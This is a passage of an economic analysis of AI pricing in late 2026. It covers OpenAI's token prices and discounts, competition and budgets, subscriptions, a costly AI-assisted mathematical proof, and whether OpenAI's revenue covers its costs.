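Pricing per task or per outcome is still metered pricing with a larger unit, so none of these proposals would have made AI literally "too cheap to meter". Earlier research found that business buyers tend to prefer flat rates, but OpenAI was not offering these customers a flat rate. With a fixed price per task, they would have known less about what they were paying for and still been uncertain of their monthly total.

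### Budgets and rivals

Collison suggested that nobody could tell an agent to do a job well but spend no more than $10,000. Altman replied that you could, and that the model would do the best it could within that limit. A spending limit answers much of the complaint about surprise bills, since the customer knows the most she will pay, though not how good the work will be.

He then raised the harder problem of competition. If one company can spend $10,000 on compute and its competitor can spend $100,000, he thought the result was obvious. In such a contest, bills may stay high however far the price of AI falls. Suppose two law firms on opposite sides of a case each spend $10,000 on AI research, and the price then falls tenfold. Either could do the same research for $1,000, but if one keeps spending $10,000, it gets ten times as much research, and the other has to match it. Both then spend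 as much as before, and neither gains an advantage.

Altman said OpenAI employees have a lot of freedom to use compute, but the company keeps no leaderboard of usage. Being among the heaviest users counts against an employee in a promotion review unless the work is clearly important. Because OpenAI can count its employees' tokens, it can discourage waste without charging them.

Altman also spoke again about abundance, saying he would prefer a trillion AIs, each slightly better than a human, to one superintelligence. He wanted OpenAI to build its own data centres, with robots doing part of the work. He admitted that the industry had argued badly for this. In his caricature, AI companies promise people cheaper goods and access to medical and legal advice, then tell them they will have no job and no control over their future.

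### Prices at the end of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as Willison points out. The table gives the cost of the same small request as before, with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

| Model and service | Input price per million | Output price per million | Cost of the request |
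|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.1 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 0.9 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, batch | $4 | $20 | 1.8 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | $8 | $40 | 3.6 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fast | $16 | $80 | 7.2 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ultrafast | $24 | $120 | 10.8 cents |

Even after its 80% price cut, Luna cost more than GPT-4o mini, which Altman announced in July 2024 with the words "towards intelligence too cheap to meter". The same request cost 0.06 cents on GPT-4o mini at that time. Luna is a much better model, so customers got far more for their money, but the list price of OpenAI's small models was no lower than it had been two years earlier.

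According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, customers who can wait up to two hours for an answer get 30% off, those who can wait eight hours get 40% off, and ultrafast service will cost six times the standard rate from March 2027. The discounts encourage customers to let OpenAI run their jobs when its chips would otherwise be idle, just as power companies sell cheaper electricity at night. Customers who can't wait pay more to be served first. Only a seller that charges by use can offer such a bargain. The prices are consistent with a shortage of chips, though a company with plenty of them might still charge impatient customers more because they are willing to pay.

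OpenAI says the cost of finished work fell much faster than the price per token. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Most of that saving must have come from using fewer tokens or from cheaper cached input, which is text the system has recently processed, because a 20% price cut can't account for it. The price of cached input fell 60%, from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens.

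The discount on cached input matters most for agents. In the earlier example of a 40-step task, only 40,000 of the 820,000 tokens the model processes are new. Excluding the charge for storing the text, the input would cost $1.18 with GPT-6 Astra and 63 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, a fall of 46%.

Willison's pelican drawings are a useful check because he paid for them himself, although there are only a handful. At the "high" setting, the new Astra's drawing cost 37% less than the old one's. At "max" it cost 40% more, 88.71 cents compared with 63.21, so the new model must have used about 75% more tokens. A customer who always chose "max" could have seen her bill rise after the price cut.

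Cheaper rival models were also available. Artificial Analysis, in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), found that Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on its index of model intelligence and cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder, also from Meta, which scored 44. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

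Whether Ergo is the better buy depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents with Ergo and $1 with Opus, and each failure takes $10 worth of an engineer's time. Ergo then costs an average of $3.60 per task, and Opus $2.50. If a failure costs less than $4.50, Ergo is cheaper. This may be why businesses with important work keep paying high prices for the best models.

### Subscriptions and free use

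Consumers still mostly paid a flat fee or nothing. The $20 monthly price of ChatGPT Plus was a rough guess. OpenAI tried $20 and $42, and users balked at $42, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman floats credit based pricing model for ChatGPT* (2025). Altman was considering charging by use in January 2025, more than a year before he talked about a meter at the BlackRock summit.

OpenAI's subscribers have usage limits, and the company passes its efficiency gains on to them mainly by letting them do more work for the same fee. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* tells subscribers that they can "get more done" within their usage limits. OpenAI still counts the tokens, but subscribers only notice the count when they reach the limit.

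Free users fared less well with the newest models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both models were available on launch day to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, but does not mention free users. In May 2024 Altman had boasted that "the best model in the world" was free in ChatGPT, without advertisements. By late 2026 the best model was for paying customers, and OpenAI had begun putting advertisements in the free version.

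### A $10 million answer

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was probably the most expensive use of AI in 2026 with a published cost. Altman told Collison that it took about $10 million of compute. The question is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, the compute cost about $11 an hour per agent.

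OpenAI spent several hundred million dollars on mathematics in total. Altman said that at first nobody knew how to organise a team of agents, for example whether to use the smartest model or more copies of a weaker one, so the company chose not to limit spending for a week to find out. Later proofs cost much less on average.

The mathematics programme shows that spending on the scale Altman described at the summit can buy a remarkable proof, although OpenAI was both the seller and the customer. The proof cost about ten billion times as much as a small request to Luna, which costs a tenth of a cent, so no flat fee could cover both.

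Altman bet that within a year of the proof, OpenAI could produce it again for a hundredth of the cost, or about $100,000. In the same answer, he said the industry gets ten times better each year at turning compute into useful results, which would cut the cost only to $1 million. A hundredfold drop isn't absurd for a problem that AI has only just solved, since prices fall fastest at that stage. But it would not make mathematics cheap for OpenAI if its researchers moved on to harder problems.

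### Whether the prices cover the costs

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. In June, 赵 had put the figure at about $1.35, though the two figures may not include the same expenses.

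These totals don't show whether OpenAI loses money on the tokens it sells. Investors covered about half of its $20.9 billion in costs, which include salaries, research, training the next models and serving people who pay nothing. If serving paying customers cost $6 billion, OpenAI was charging them well above the marginal cost and spending the margin on everything else. If it cost $12 billion, OpenAI spent $1.20 to serve each dollar of sales, and selling more tokens would have increased the loss. 赵 blames most of the loss on inference and on AI companies pricing below cost to win customers, but does not separate paying customers from free users.

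Higher prices might not close the gap. If the price elasticity of demand is above 1, raising prices would reduce OpenAI's revenue, though it would also save some inference costs. If demand is inelastic, raising prices would increase revenue, but customers who object to their bills can switch to Muse Ember or Ergo.

OpenAI's revenue growth also seemed to have slowed. By the end of November, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in December. Many outlets had reported $70 billion in September, but Axios later explained that this figure included the full value of sales through partners. OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing". Altman had said in June that demand for tokens was growing faster than prices were falling, in which case revenue should keep rising. Two flat months are too few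 to prove him wrong, and a chip shortage could have held back sales even if demand was still growing.

The data centre in Saline shows roughly how much revenue OpenAI needs. Faber said the one-gigawatt project would cost $16 billion for the site and buildings and at least $30 billion for what goes inside. Altman said he was "very confident" that it would earn its investors a return. To recover $46 billion over five years with a yearly return of 10%, the owners must collect about $12.1 billion a year, most of it from OpenAI, the main customer. OpenAI wants ten gigawatts by 2030, but its entire revenue in November would have covered that month's payments for about four such data centres, with almost nothing left for electricity or staff.
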